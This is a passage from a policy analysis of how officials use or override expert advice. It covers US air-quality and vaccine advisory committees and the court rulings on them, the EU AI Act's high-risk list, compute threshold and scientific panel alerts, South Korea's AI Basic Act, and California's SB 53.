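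A category called "high-risk" would put an AI minister in the same position. If hiring software improved and the regulator advised taking it out of the category, the minister would face headlines about declaring it safe, and might refuse even if the duties no longer prevented many wrongful rejections. Suppliers just below the threshold could also advertise their products as officially not high-risk. More neutral names might help a little. The name "Category 1" in the Online Safety Act doesn't indicate danger to parents, though Kirsty Blackman still wanted suicide forums on an official list partly as a warning. A separate public warning would have met that need without changing anyone's legal duties.

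## Air quality and vaccines in the United States: courts enforce explanations, and officials replace the advisers

British Home Secretaries have only promised to explain why they reject advice on drugs, and nobody can overturn a decision because the explanation was weak. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to explain itself when it departs from advice on air pollution. The EPA sets national limits on pollutants after hearing from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, and courts have sent limits back when the agency explained them badly. But the EPA Administrator also appoints the committee. Since 2017, administrations of both parties have used that power to change its membership, and the Health Secretary replaced vaccine advisers in 2025.

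### What the Clean Air Act requires

The EPA sets two kinds of limit for each major pollutant. A primary limit protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and a secondary limit protects things such as crops, wildlife and clear views. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7409*, a seven-member committee reviews the limits every five years and recommends changes.

When the EPA proposes a limit, it must summarise the committee's findings and recommendations. If the proposal differs from the recommendations "in any important respect", the EPA must explain why, and again in the final rule. The public can therefore read and criticise the explanation before the decision is final, whereas Britain's Online Safety Act lets a minister wait to explain until after Parliament has voted.

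States, companies and campaigners can challenge the final rule in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. As in British judicial review, the judges examine the EPA's reasoning but do not set the limit themselves. When Congress created the committee in 1977, it expected both the EPA and judges to use the committee's views.

### The particle limit of 2006

Fine particles come mainly from burning fuel, as in engines and power stations, and studies link them to early death. In 2006 the EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre of air but left the annual limit at 15, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the annual limit back to the agency.

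The committee had relied partly on three studies that linked short spells of pollution to ill health in places where the annual average was already below 15. The EPA did not dispute the findings but replied that it was "more appropriate" to use studies of short exposure for the daily limit and studies of long exposure for the annual one. The judges found this inadequate, partly because the EPA had used short-exposure studies to set the annual limit in 1997 and had not properly explained why it no longer thought them useful.

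Suppose a city's air averages 14.5 micrograms over the year and reaches 30 on its worst days. It meets both limits, so the daily limit doesn't require it to make its air any cleaner, although the studies had found harm at annual averages below 15. The EPA argued that cleaning up the worst days would also improve ordinary days, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But those improvements probably came from controls on other pollutants, and a city that already met the daily limit would not have to clean up its worst days.

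The court also thought the EPA had "too hastily discounted" two studies of children's lungs. But it let the agency disregard a risk assessment that both the committee and the EPA's own staff considered reliable. The assessment predicted 3,700 early deaths in nine cities under the EPA's limits, and suggested an annual limit of 12 might cut that number by 80 per cent. The EPA answered that the underlying studies could not show whether particles become harmless below some level, so the model would predict benefits however low the limit was set. The judges accepted this answer because it addressed the assessment's weakness.

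The court also sent back the secondary limit on particles, which was meant to reduce haze. The committee wanted a separate limit measured around midday, when humidity is lowest and interferes least. The EPA reused the health limits, noting that 27 per cent of counties would fail them, compared with only 24 per cent for one version of the committee's proposal. But in the same table, 47 to 85 per cent of counties failed six other versions. The committee had already warned that the EPA's comparison rested on "a numerical coincidence". The EPA had also never identified how much visibility the public needed, which the Act required it to do.

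Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) remarked on how much weight the court gave the overruled advisers and staff. But the judges refused to consider another letter that the committee sent the EPA shortly after the Administrator signed the rule, because it came too late to be part of the record.

### The ozone limit of 2008

Ground-level ozone damages lungs and plants. In 2008 the EPA lowered the primary limit from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million. The committee's panel of 23 scientists had unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070, and had later told the EPA that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported going no higher than 0.070. Some states and health groups sued for a stricter limit, while Mississippi and industry groups sued for a looser one. The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges to the primary limit in *State of Mississippi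 v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

Much of the argument was about laboratory experiments in which a scientist named Adams exposed groups of thirty volunteers to ozone. At 0.060, no more than six volunteers lost a tenth or more of their lung function, and Adams tested nothing between 0.060 and 0.080. One of the committee's own advisers called the number of data points "pitiful". The EPA reasoned that harm was well established at 0.080 but increasingly uncertain at lower levels, and that a limit below 0.075 might be stricter than health required.

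The judges distinguished two ways the EPA can disagree with the committee. If the EPA disputes the committee's science, it must give "a sound scientific reason". It can also accept the science and explain why it would strike a different balance between caution and overregulation, and courts review that choice more lightly. European judges in *Pfizer* similarly required scientific reasons for rejecting scientific findings.

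The EPA's explanation was vague about what happens at 0.070. The court said this vagueness would have been unacceptable if the committee had concluded that harm was likely at that level. But the committee had not said whether 0.070 was a scientific finding or its view of a sensible safety margin, and it had admitted uncertainty about what level would protect everyone. The judges therefore treated the dispute as a disagreement between two policy judgements and upheld the Administrator's.

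Advisers therefore have to state their findings separately from their preferences. In the hiring-software example, a regulator that only recommends a threshold of 10,000 applications has mixed the two. If it also states how many wrongful rejections it expects from the 340 products in dispute, a minister who doubts that estimate has to respond with evidence.

The secondary ozone limit failed on different grounds. Ozone harms plants through the total dose they receive over a growing season, so all but one member of the panel wanted a seasonal limit. The EPA agreed that a seasonal measure made more biological sense, but reused the eight-hour health limit because the two seemed to overlap. The court sent the limit back because, as with haze, the EPA had not specified the level of protection that the public welfare required. It did not decide whether the EPA had properly answered the committee.

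| Dispute | What the committee wanted | The EPA's main reason for refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual particle limit | 13 to 14 instead of 15 | Short-exposure studies belong with the daily limit | Sent back |
| Particle risk assessment | The EPA to treat it as reliable | The model cannot tell whether low levels are harmless | Upheld |
| Haze | A separate midday limit | The health limits protect visibility enough | Sent back |
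| Ozone and health | No more than 0.070 | Harm is too uncertain below 0.075 | Upheld |
| Ozone and plants | A separate seasonal limit | The health limit overlaps with it | Sent back |

Under these rulings, an adequate explanation addresses the particular evidence or model that the advisers relied on and shows why it supports a different conclusion. Saying that another approach is "more appropriate" is not enough. The EPA's lawyers cannot supply the missing reason later, since the court ignored an argument that first appeared in their brief. Whether an explanation is adequate also has little to do with whether the decision is right. Lazarus (2013) points out that Lisa Jackson, who ran the EPA after 2008, herself thought the ozone limit was too weak when she announced that the agency would reconsider it.

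### How long a better answer took

The EPA replaced the annual particle limit in December 2012, almost four years after the ruling, and set it at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. States and campaigners had gone back to court to get a deadline. The old limit stayed in force until it was replaced, because the judges did not want to remove its protection while the EPA reconsidered. On haze, the agency named a target but kept the same daily limit, so winning in court over the agency's reasons did not guarantee a different result.

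The ozone litigation was slower. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ozone NAAQS Litigation Group et al v EPA* records a petition in May 2008 and a ruling in July 2013, with a long pause in between while the EPA reconsidered the limits before abandoning the effort. The agency lowered the primary limit to 0.070 in 2015, nine years after the committee's advice. It also revised the secondary limit, but the D.C. Circuit (2019) sent that limit back again.

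An Administrator who rejects advice for poor reasons can therefore lose in court and still keep the preferred limit for years. This makes overriding advice easier than the strict language of the judgments suggests. Still, states and campaigners had a duty they could enforce in court, which critics of the nitrous oxide ban did not.

### Replacing the air committee, 2017 to 2026

The duty to explain applies only when the EPA disagrees with the committee, so an Administrator can also avoid it by changing the committee. The Act requires the committee to include one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician and one representative of state pollution agencies. It sets no terms of office and does not protect members from dismissal. In 2008, when the committee was sharply criticising several of the EPA's decisions, its members came largely from universities and private research institutes,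 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the first EPA head under Donald Trump, barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that the money compromised their independence. Critics objected that the rule kept out academics while admitting people who worked for the companies the EPA regulates. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had not adequately explained why it dropped its earlier view that grant holders could serve. A New York court also ruled against the policy. By then Pruitt and his successor, Andrew Wheeler, had filled the air committee with their own choices.

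Wheeler had also disbanded the panel of outside specialists that advised the committee on particles, as part of an effort to finish reviews faster. In 2019 most of the remaining committee, chaired by the consultant Louis Anthony Cox, advised keeping the annual particle limit at 12. Members of the disbanded panel met on their own and recommended 8 to 10. Wheeler kept 12 in December 2020. This matched the majority's advice, so he did not have to justify departing from it on the annual limit.

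Michael Regan, the EPA head under Joe Biden, dismissed the whole committee in March 2021. He said he was restoring scientific integrity after his predecessors' changes, including the ban on grant holders. Most members of his new committee recommended 8 to 10, and in 2024 he set the limit at 9. Newer studies explain some of the change in advice, but both Administrators could choose their advisers and then follow them. Cox and Stanley Young, another dismissed EPA adviser, sued over the lack of industry members on the new committee, but a judge refused to block the committee in 2022.

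The second Trump administration dismissed the members again in January 2025. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) named seven replacements for two-year terms more than thirteen months later. Lee Zeldin, the new Administrator, promised "rigorous, independent, evidence-based" advice and a stronger voice for the states. Cox is chair again, and Young is a member. Two others work for state agencies in Indiana and Texas, one works for the steelmaker Nucor, and one works for Orion, which makes carbon black, a fine powder used in tyres. The seventh is a doctor from a Colorado eye practice. The announcement does not identify which of them belongs to the National Academy of Sciences.

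People from industry know how factories work, which may help when the EPA considers how to apply a limit. That knowledge is less useful for setting the limit, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it does so. Employees of companies that must meet the limits also have a conflict of interest at least as obvious as that of academics with EPA grants.

Regan's purge could set a harmful precedent even if it was better justified than Zeldin's new committee. Regan could point to an unlawful policy and a disbanded panel, and he appointed members with more of the relevant expertise. But he dismissed everyone, which gave successors with the same power a recent example of its use. Political capture through appointments is also hard to detect from the rules themselves, because the EPA appears to be following independent advice.

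### The vaccine committee, 2025 to 2026

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on vaccines. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He said persistent conflicts of interest with drug companies had made the committee a rubber stamp, and that only removing every member would restore public trust.

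Dismissed members and medical groups replied that the committee already required members to declare their interests and abstain from affected votes. That is a good objection to removing all 17, since Kennedy could have dismissed only those with serious undeclared conflicts. His department also gave the more political reason that, without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

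The new committee voted to weaken recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 shots more broadly. On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children. Techdirt, a website strongly critical of Kennedy, saw no indication that his new committee had asked for this. His department seems to have made its largest change without the committee's advice, even though he had gained control of that advice.

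The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that Judge Brian Murphy ruled on 16 March that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people and so broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a balanced membership. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the committee's votes and blocked the January cuts.

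The administration appealed only against the order on the 13 appointees. In June the medical groups opposed its request for a faster hearing, arguing that the health department had itself stalled for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. At the 6 October hearing, the judges seemed more troubled by Murphy's remedy than by the finding behind it. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained in the order why blocking the appointees was legally authorised or justified. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that a judge could not tell what authority the order rested on. The court did not rule that day.

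Murphy's order protected the old recommendations, but it left the country without a working committee. By the October hearing, the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The government said the committee lacked the quorum needed to advise on flu shots and other vaccines, and that any new appointments might need a court's approval.

### Appointment rules that would have made a difference

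Fixed terms alone did not protect the vaccine advisers. Their staggered terms would have made a new administration wait until 2028 to appoint a majority, but Kennedy could dismiss members early. A law allowing dismissal only for misconduct or a serious conflict of interest, established against the individual member, would have prevented the mass removals of 2021 and 2025. Such limits can raise constitutional objections in the United States, but they should be easier to defend for advisers than for officials who exercise power themselves.

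Such protection would not have stopped Pruitt, who changed the committee largely by changing who was eligible. To stop him, Congress would have had to write the conflict-of-interest rules itself and apply them to salaries from regulated companies as well as to research grants. More exact qualifications would also have helped. The Clean Air Act requires a physician, for example, but does not require that physician to know about lungs. Courts could enforce a requirement for expertise in the effects of air pollution more easily than one for "balance". One judge found lack of balance insufficient reason to block Regan's committee, while another blocked most of Kennedy's on that ground.

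Once enough protected members leave, an Administrator can still reshape a committee. Requiring the Administrator to choose from National Academies nominees, for example, would make this harder. But it would also give the scientific establishment more control over who advises on its own research, so Pruitt's concern about grants would remain. Making advisers harder to override also protects bad advice, as the threshold example in the interest-rate section showed. Terms of moderate length and published reasons for each appointment would leave elected officials some influence without letting them replace everyone at once.

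Members should also stay until qualified successors take over. The air committee would then have had no thirteen-month gap, and a judge who found a mass dismissal unlawful could have reinstated the old vaccine advisers instead of leaving the seats empty. But none of these rules would have prevented the CDC's January decision if the agency could act without asking the committee. Preventing such a decision takes a separate rule requiring the agency to obtain advice first, as Britain's Online Safety Act required for the first thresholds.

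## The EU AI Act: the Commission decides which systems and models carry extra duties

The American agencies had to hear from their advisers, even if they then replaced those advisers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the list of high-risk uses of AI, or designate a powerful model as posing a systemic risk, without a recommendation from any independent expert body. A panel of 60 scientists can warn it about a dangerous model, but the Commission can drop the warning without explaining why.

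The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and general-purpose models by how capable they are. A system is a product with a purpose, such as software that screens job applications. A general-purpose model is technology that many products can share, such as the model behind a chatbot.

### High-risk systems

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one. Any other system can be high-risk only if its intended use appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

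Annex III lists software that filters job applications and sets no minimum number of users. The Act would therefore cover the product in the hiring-software example whether it handled 10,000 applications a year or 100,000.

A supplier can still avoid the extra duties by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The supplier must record its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The original Act also required the supplier to summarise its reasons briefly in the database, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law simplifying the Act, deleted that requirement. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but the public no longer gets the summary.

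### Changing the high-risk list

Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify uses on the list if they fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*. Only new legislation can add a ninth area. The Commission must consider, among other things, how widely people will use the system, what data it processes, how much harm it has done or could do, and whether people can reverse its results. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection.

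The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can each veto a change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can also take the power away from the Commission. Neither has to give reasons. If neither objects, the change takes effect, whereas both Houses of the British Parliament had to approve the online safety thresholds.

Article 7 gives no independent expert body a formal right to recommend changes to the list of high-risk uses. The Commission consults experts from the member states, but they do not issue a public recommendation that it must follow or answer. The Commission must, however, review the list every year and report its findings to Parliament and the Council.

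It is also unclear whether the Commission can use this power yet. The Future of Life Institute lists Article 7 as applying from December 2027, because the simplification law postponed the whole section of the Act that contains it. But another article gives the Commission the power for five years from August 2024, which suggests the legislators expected the Commission to be able to use it sooner.

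### The first yearly review

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published on 20 May, was the first yearly review. It proposed no changes to Annex III.

The Commission had asked national governments, consulted the public and searched a database of AI incidents. Many governments saw no need for changes, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought it too early to amend rules that did not yet apply.

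The consultation drew 547 responses, and around 20 per cent of respondents suggested additions to Annex III. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the remaining 80 per cent is poor evidence that respondents supported it.

The incident search covered 3,791 reports from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly from the media. The Commission examined about 30 per cent of them in detail, and about a third of those (roughly 380) probably fell within the eight areas. It found that a "considerable number" did not clearly match any listed use. Many of these concerned political disinformation, which the Commission thought other EU laws already partly addressed.

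In the review, one government and several respondents wanted therapy chatbots added to the list. The Commission accepted that most did not fit any listed use, but pointed out that medical device law covers some of them and that the Act already bans harmful manipulation. It decided to monitor them and collect more evidence. It made similar decisions about software for screening tenants and collecting debts.

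In giving these reasons, the Commission addressed particular proposals, which Peter Kyle did not do for Wikipedia when he set the online safety thresholds. But the Commission relied too much on the lack of evidence. For example, it rejected a proposal to cover AI that helps decide who gets a firearms licence because there was "scant evidence" that such uses met the criteria. Article 7 also covers potential harm, and national regulators will not gather much evidence about high-risk systems until the rules apply.

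The review was also slow. Its incident data ended in May 2025 and its consultation closed that July, ten months before publication. The Commission's next assessment is due in 2026.

The same report found a possible gap in the Act's list of banned practices, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Most governments at a meeting a year earlier had seen no need to change the list. The European Parliament and Council then banned both kinds of system in the simplification law, with effect from 2 December 2026. Parliament adopted its position only 27 days after the report, so the report probably did not prompt the change.

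### The delay and the draft guidelines

The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the simplification law entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before that start date.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
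| Safety components and regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The Commission had proposed starting the Annex III duties six months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and no later than December 2027. Parliament and the Council instead set a fixed date, which removed the Commission's discretion over the timing.

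The delay could affect some products for much longer than sixteen months. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

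Companies also need to know what each item on the list covers. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared for consultation only in May. In its yearly review, the Commission had left several disputed cases to these guidelines, including some employment software and systems that spread political disinformation.

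Guidelines interpret the list without amending it, so the veto over amendments does not apply to them. They can still matter a great deal, as Ofcom's interpretation of "content recommender system" did for Wikipedia. Courts can reject the Commission's interpretation, but a company that the guidelines appear to exempt has no reason to challenge it in court.

### General-purpose models and the computation threshold

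RGPD's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Article 51, which covers models with "high impact capabilities" and models that the Commission decides are equivalent. Their developers must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.02 × 10^25 to train on 17 trillion, just above it.

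The difference in danger between those two models could be negligible, and a better training method could make the smaller one more capable. But a developer can estimate its computation before training starts, whereas it may not discover what a model can do until afterwards. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the threshold is under review. The Commission can change it, subject to the same veto as changes to Annex III. (California's threshold is ten times higher.)

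The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject any argument it finds insufficient, but the article sets no deadline for its answer.

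The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, even if the model is below the computation threshold. It applies criteria in another annex, including the model's size, training data, abilities and number of users. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if new reasons have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

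### The scientific panel

The Commission's power to designate smaller models is useful only if it learns which ones are dangerous. One purpose of the scientific panel is to tell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules.

The Commission selects up to 60 experts for the panel from an open call, for renewable two-year terms. It must appoint between one and three people from each EU country, and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if enough suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The panel recommends one of its members as chair, and the Commission makes the appointment.

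During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any other interest that might compromise them, including relevant interests of close family members. The regulation does not expressly bar someone who recently left an AI company or owns shares in one from serving as an expert.

The Commission can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no power to dismiss one for unwelcome advice. The experts therefore have better protection than American air and vaccine advisers had. Still, the Commission could decline to renew a critic's appointment after two years.

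The panel also depends on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office jointly runs the panel's secretariat, and the secretariat must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Experts are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for warnings they prepare on their own initiative.

The Commission was slow to set up the panel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, applications closed in September 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the first duties on general-purpose models began.

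### Warnings the Commission can close without reasons

The panel's formal warning is called a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. A majority of all members must support it, which means 31 votes on the current panel.

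Panel members may have to vote on an alert without seeing the best evidence. A third of them must authorise any request for a developer's internal documents, and the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the three members working on the task can then read the documents, so at least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert would come from people who had not seen them.

After receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to evaluate it and decide whether to use its powers. These include demanding information, testing the model and asking the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If the AI Office decides not to use them, it must close the alert. Neither Article 90 nor the panel's regulation requires it to give reasons to the panel or the public.

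The omission is striking because the AI Office owes reasons when it refuses similar requests.

| Request to the AI Office | Deadline for an answer | Reasons for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A national regulator wants the panel's help | Two weeks | Required |
| The panel wants documents from a model's developer | Two weeks | Required |
| A national regulator wants an investigation of an AI system that the AI Office supervises | Four months | Required |
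| The panel wants action on a dangerous model | Two weeks | Not required |

The European Parliament and Council added the third duty in July 2026. It covers many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. A national regulator that complained about the chatbot would therefore be entitled to an explanation if the AI Office did nothing, but the panel would have no such right after warning about the model inside the chatbot.

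The arrangement partly resembles a comply-or-explain duty, because experts send a reasoned alert and the AI Office must decide by a short deadline. But the Office need not follow the alert or explain why it has not. The Financial Policy Committee's recommendations to the British Treasury have the same weakness, although they normally become public within six weeks. The panel's secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but the regulation does not specify whether an alert counts as either.

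General EU law might require more explanation than the AI Act does. EU institutions must give reasons for their legal acts, so a designated developer would receive an explanation and could challenge the designation in court. Closing an alert changes nobody's legal duties, so it may not count as a legal act that requires reasons. It is also uncertain whether the strict *Pfizer* standard for rejecting scientific advice would apply to a suspicion that the panel raised on its own initiative.

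The panel's power to send alerts took effect on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the panel has sent any, or whether the Commission has designated any model below the computation threshold. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but nobody has to announce when an alert arrives or when the AI Office closes it.

### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose a company releases the 100-billion-parameter model described above, which took 9 × 10^24 operations to train. Some panel members test it and find that it can help an amateur break into hospital computer networks. The dates below are invented, but the deadlines come from the Act and the panel's regulation.

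| Date | What happens | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company releases the model without notifying the Commission | None, unless the model has high-impact capabilities despite its size |
| 18 January | A third of the panel backs a request for the company's safety tests | The AI Office has until 1 February |
| 1 February | The Commission asks for the tests and allows the company four weeks | The Commission chooses the period |
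| 15 March | The panel votes for an alert and sends it | The AI Office has until 29 March |
| 26 March | The AI Office asks the panel for more information | The two weeks start again when the panel answers |
| 12 April | The panel answers | The AI Office has until 26 April |
| 26 April | The AI Office opens an inquiry | None for completing it |
| 1 September | The Commission designates the model | None for reaching this decision |
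| 1 March 2028 | The company can first request reassessment | Six months after designation |

The company can sell the model throughout the sixteen weeks between its release and the AI Office's decision to open an inquiry. If the company has also let people download the model, a later restriction will not remove their copies.

The AI Office's question of 26 March postpones its deadline by four weeks. The Office may have a good reason for asking, since a claim about hospital networks needs careful checking. But the regulation does not limit how many questions it can ask, just as EU medicines law does not limit how often the Commission can return an opinion to the European Medicines Agency.

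If the AI Office closed the alert on 26 April, the panel could not demand an explanation, though it could send another alert with better evidence. A sympathetic national regulator might be able to get an explanation by complaining about the company's chatbot, if it had good grounds to suspect that the company had broken the Act. The AI Office would then have four months to open proceedings or explain why it would not.

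If the Commission designates its model, the company has about two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. It would have to go to court if it thought the designation was wrong from the start, because a request for reassessment must rely on new reasons. If the Commission instead closes the alert, patients at a hospital that attackers later hit would find it much harder to challenge that decision, even if they learned of it.

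### Commission discretion or a stronger panel

One argument for leaving the Commission free to decide is that the panel needs only a reason to suspect danger to issue an alert, and most of its members may not have seen the developer's documents. The AI Office can investigate properly, and must choose which of many possible risks its staff should spend time on. The elected European Parliament can question the Commission about those choices and, in an extreme case, dismiss it, but has no such power over the panel.

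Publicity could also do harm. An explanation of why a model's hacking abilities were tolerable might reveal to criminals what it can do, and an unfounded alert could damage a company's reputation. These risks justify keeping some details from the public, but not withholding the AI Office's reasons from the panel, whose members have already promised confidentiality. The Office must tell the panel why it refuses a request for documents, even though such refusals can involve the same secrets.

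Supporters of a stronger panel can argue that a dangerous model below the computation threshold may escape the extra duties unless its developer voluntarily notifies the Commission or somebody persuades the Commission to act. The Commission has to promote the use of AI as well as protect people from it, and it currently faces almost no consequences if it ignores an alert to help a promising European company.

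Companies and governments have pressed for lighter or later duties. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly but unsuccessfully proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the most capable models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Within days a Commission spokesman ruled out a pause, but that November the Commission proposed the delay to the high-risk duties.

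This sequence is evidence of influence, though not proof. The technical standards really were late, and companies would have struggled to follow the rules without them. The delay also left in place the duties on the most capable models.

The evidence from the consultation for the yearly review is more mixed. Companies sent 150 responses and civil society organisations sent 56. Other associations sent 93, many of which may also have represented business. The Commission did not propose removing any use from the high-risk list, but it did not add any either, so the governments' view that changes were premature had the same result as lobbying to keep the list short.

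Those decisions at least left a public record of proposals and replies. If a government privately asked the Commission to protect a national AI company from an alert, the AI Office could close the alert without leaving a public record. The arrangement therefore fails the capture test, even if nobody has yet abused it.

Outside interests would have more reason to try to capture a more powerful panel, and its conflict-of-interest rules barely cover jobs that members hold before or after their two-year term. Requiring the AI Office to answer the panel's alerts would carry less of this risk than giving the panel a binding vote, because the Office could still reject a bad alert by explaining what was wrong with it.

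## South Korea and the United States: ministers, legislators and courts in AI designation

The EU's AI Office can close a warning from its scientific panel without giving reasons. South Korea and the United States divide the work differently. In South Korea, a company can ask the science minister whether its own system counts as risky. In California, a state department advises legislators on which models the law should cover. The US Secretary of War has designated an American AI company as a risk to national security, and two courts disagreed about whether his reasons were sufficient. Congress is considering drafts, including one from that company, on who should be able to stop a dangerous model.

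### South Korea: the company asks and the minister confirms

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, which it defines largely by a list of uses, as the EU does. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the list includes hiring, assessing school pupils and deciding who qualifies for public services. The product in the hiring-software example would therefore probably count. The government can add other areas by presidential decree, and the item that allows this does not require it to consult an expert body first.

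Article 33 of the Act, as the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, sets out how a particular system gets its label:

1. The company reviews whether its system is high-impact before offering it.
2. If it is unsure, it may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the answer.
3. The minister must respond, and may set up an expert committee for advice.

The minister can therefore decide without any expert advice. If there is a committee, Article 33 does not require the minister to follow its advice or publish reasons for disagreeing. The article leaves the detailed procedure to a decree. It also does not require the minister to publish confirmations, so outsiders may struggle to count them, let alone compare them with the committee's advice.

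The people with the most reason to want an explanation of the minister's decision may never learn that it was made. If a supplier of hiring software asks whether its product is high-impact and the minister says it is not, the supplier is content and job applicants don't know that anyone asked. If the minister says the product is high-impact, the supplier knows about the decision and has lawyers to contest it. Any pressure on the minister to give careful reasons will therefore come mostly from companies that want to stay out of the category.

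A company that never asks the minister whether its AI system is high-risk could still face an investigation. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the minister can investigate suspected breaches, including after a complaint. But somebody has to notice the breach first, which is hard if the software rejects people without telling them why.

The minister is also responsible for promoting the AI industry. The index of the Act published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists a chapter on developing the technology and fostering the industry, with articles on start-ups, data centres and support for small companies. A minister who wants Korean AI companies to grow has a reason to interpret "high-impact" narrowly. This incentive is not evidence that any minister has done so, but under Article 33 there would be little record if one did.

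The government has at least been quick to revise the arrangement. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* judged the 2025 preparations insufficient. The government promulgated amendments to the Act two days before it came into force and changed the decree in July. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the science ministry has since opened an early review in which companies, academics and civil society can propose refinements.

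### California: yearly advice that legislators can ignore

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, regulates AI models rather than their uses. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

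From 2027, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update these definitions. The department must consider, among other things, the thresholds in federal and international rules and whether a developer can work out before training that the law will apply. It sends its report to the Legislature, but SB 53 does not require the Legislature to reply.

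The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that earlier drafts of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General change its definitions by regulation. The final version removed that power, so any change requires a new law. Elected legislators therefore decide in public how far the law should reach, and courts are unlikely to have to rule on whether an official exceeded a delegated power.

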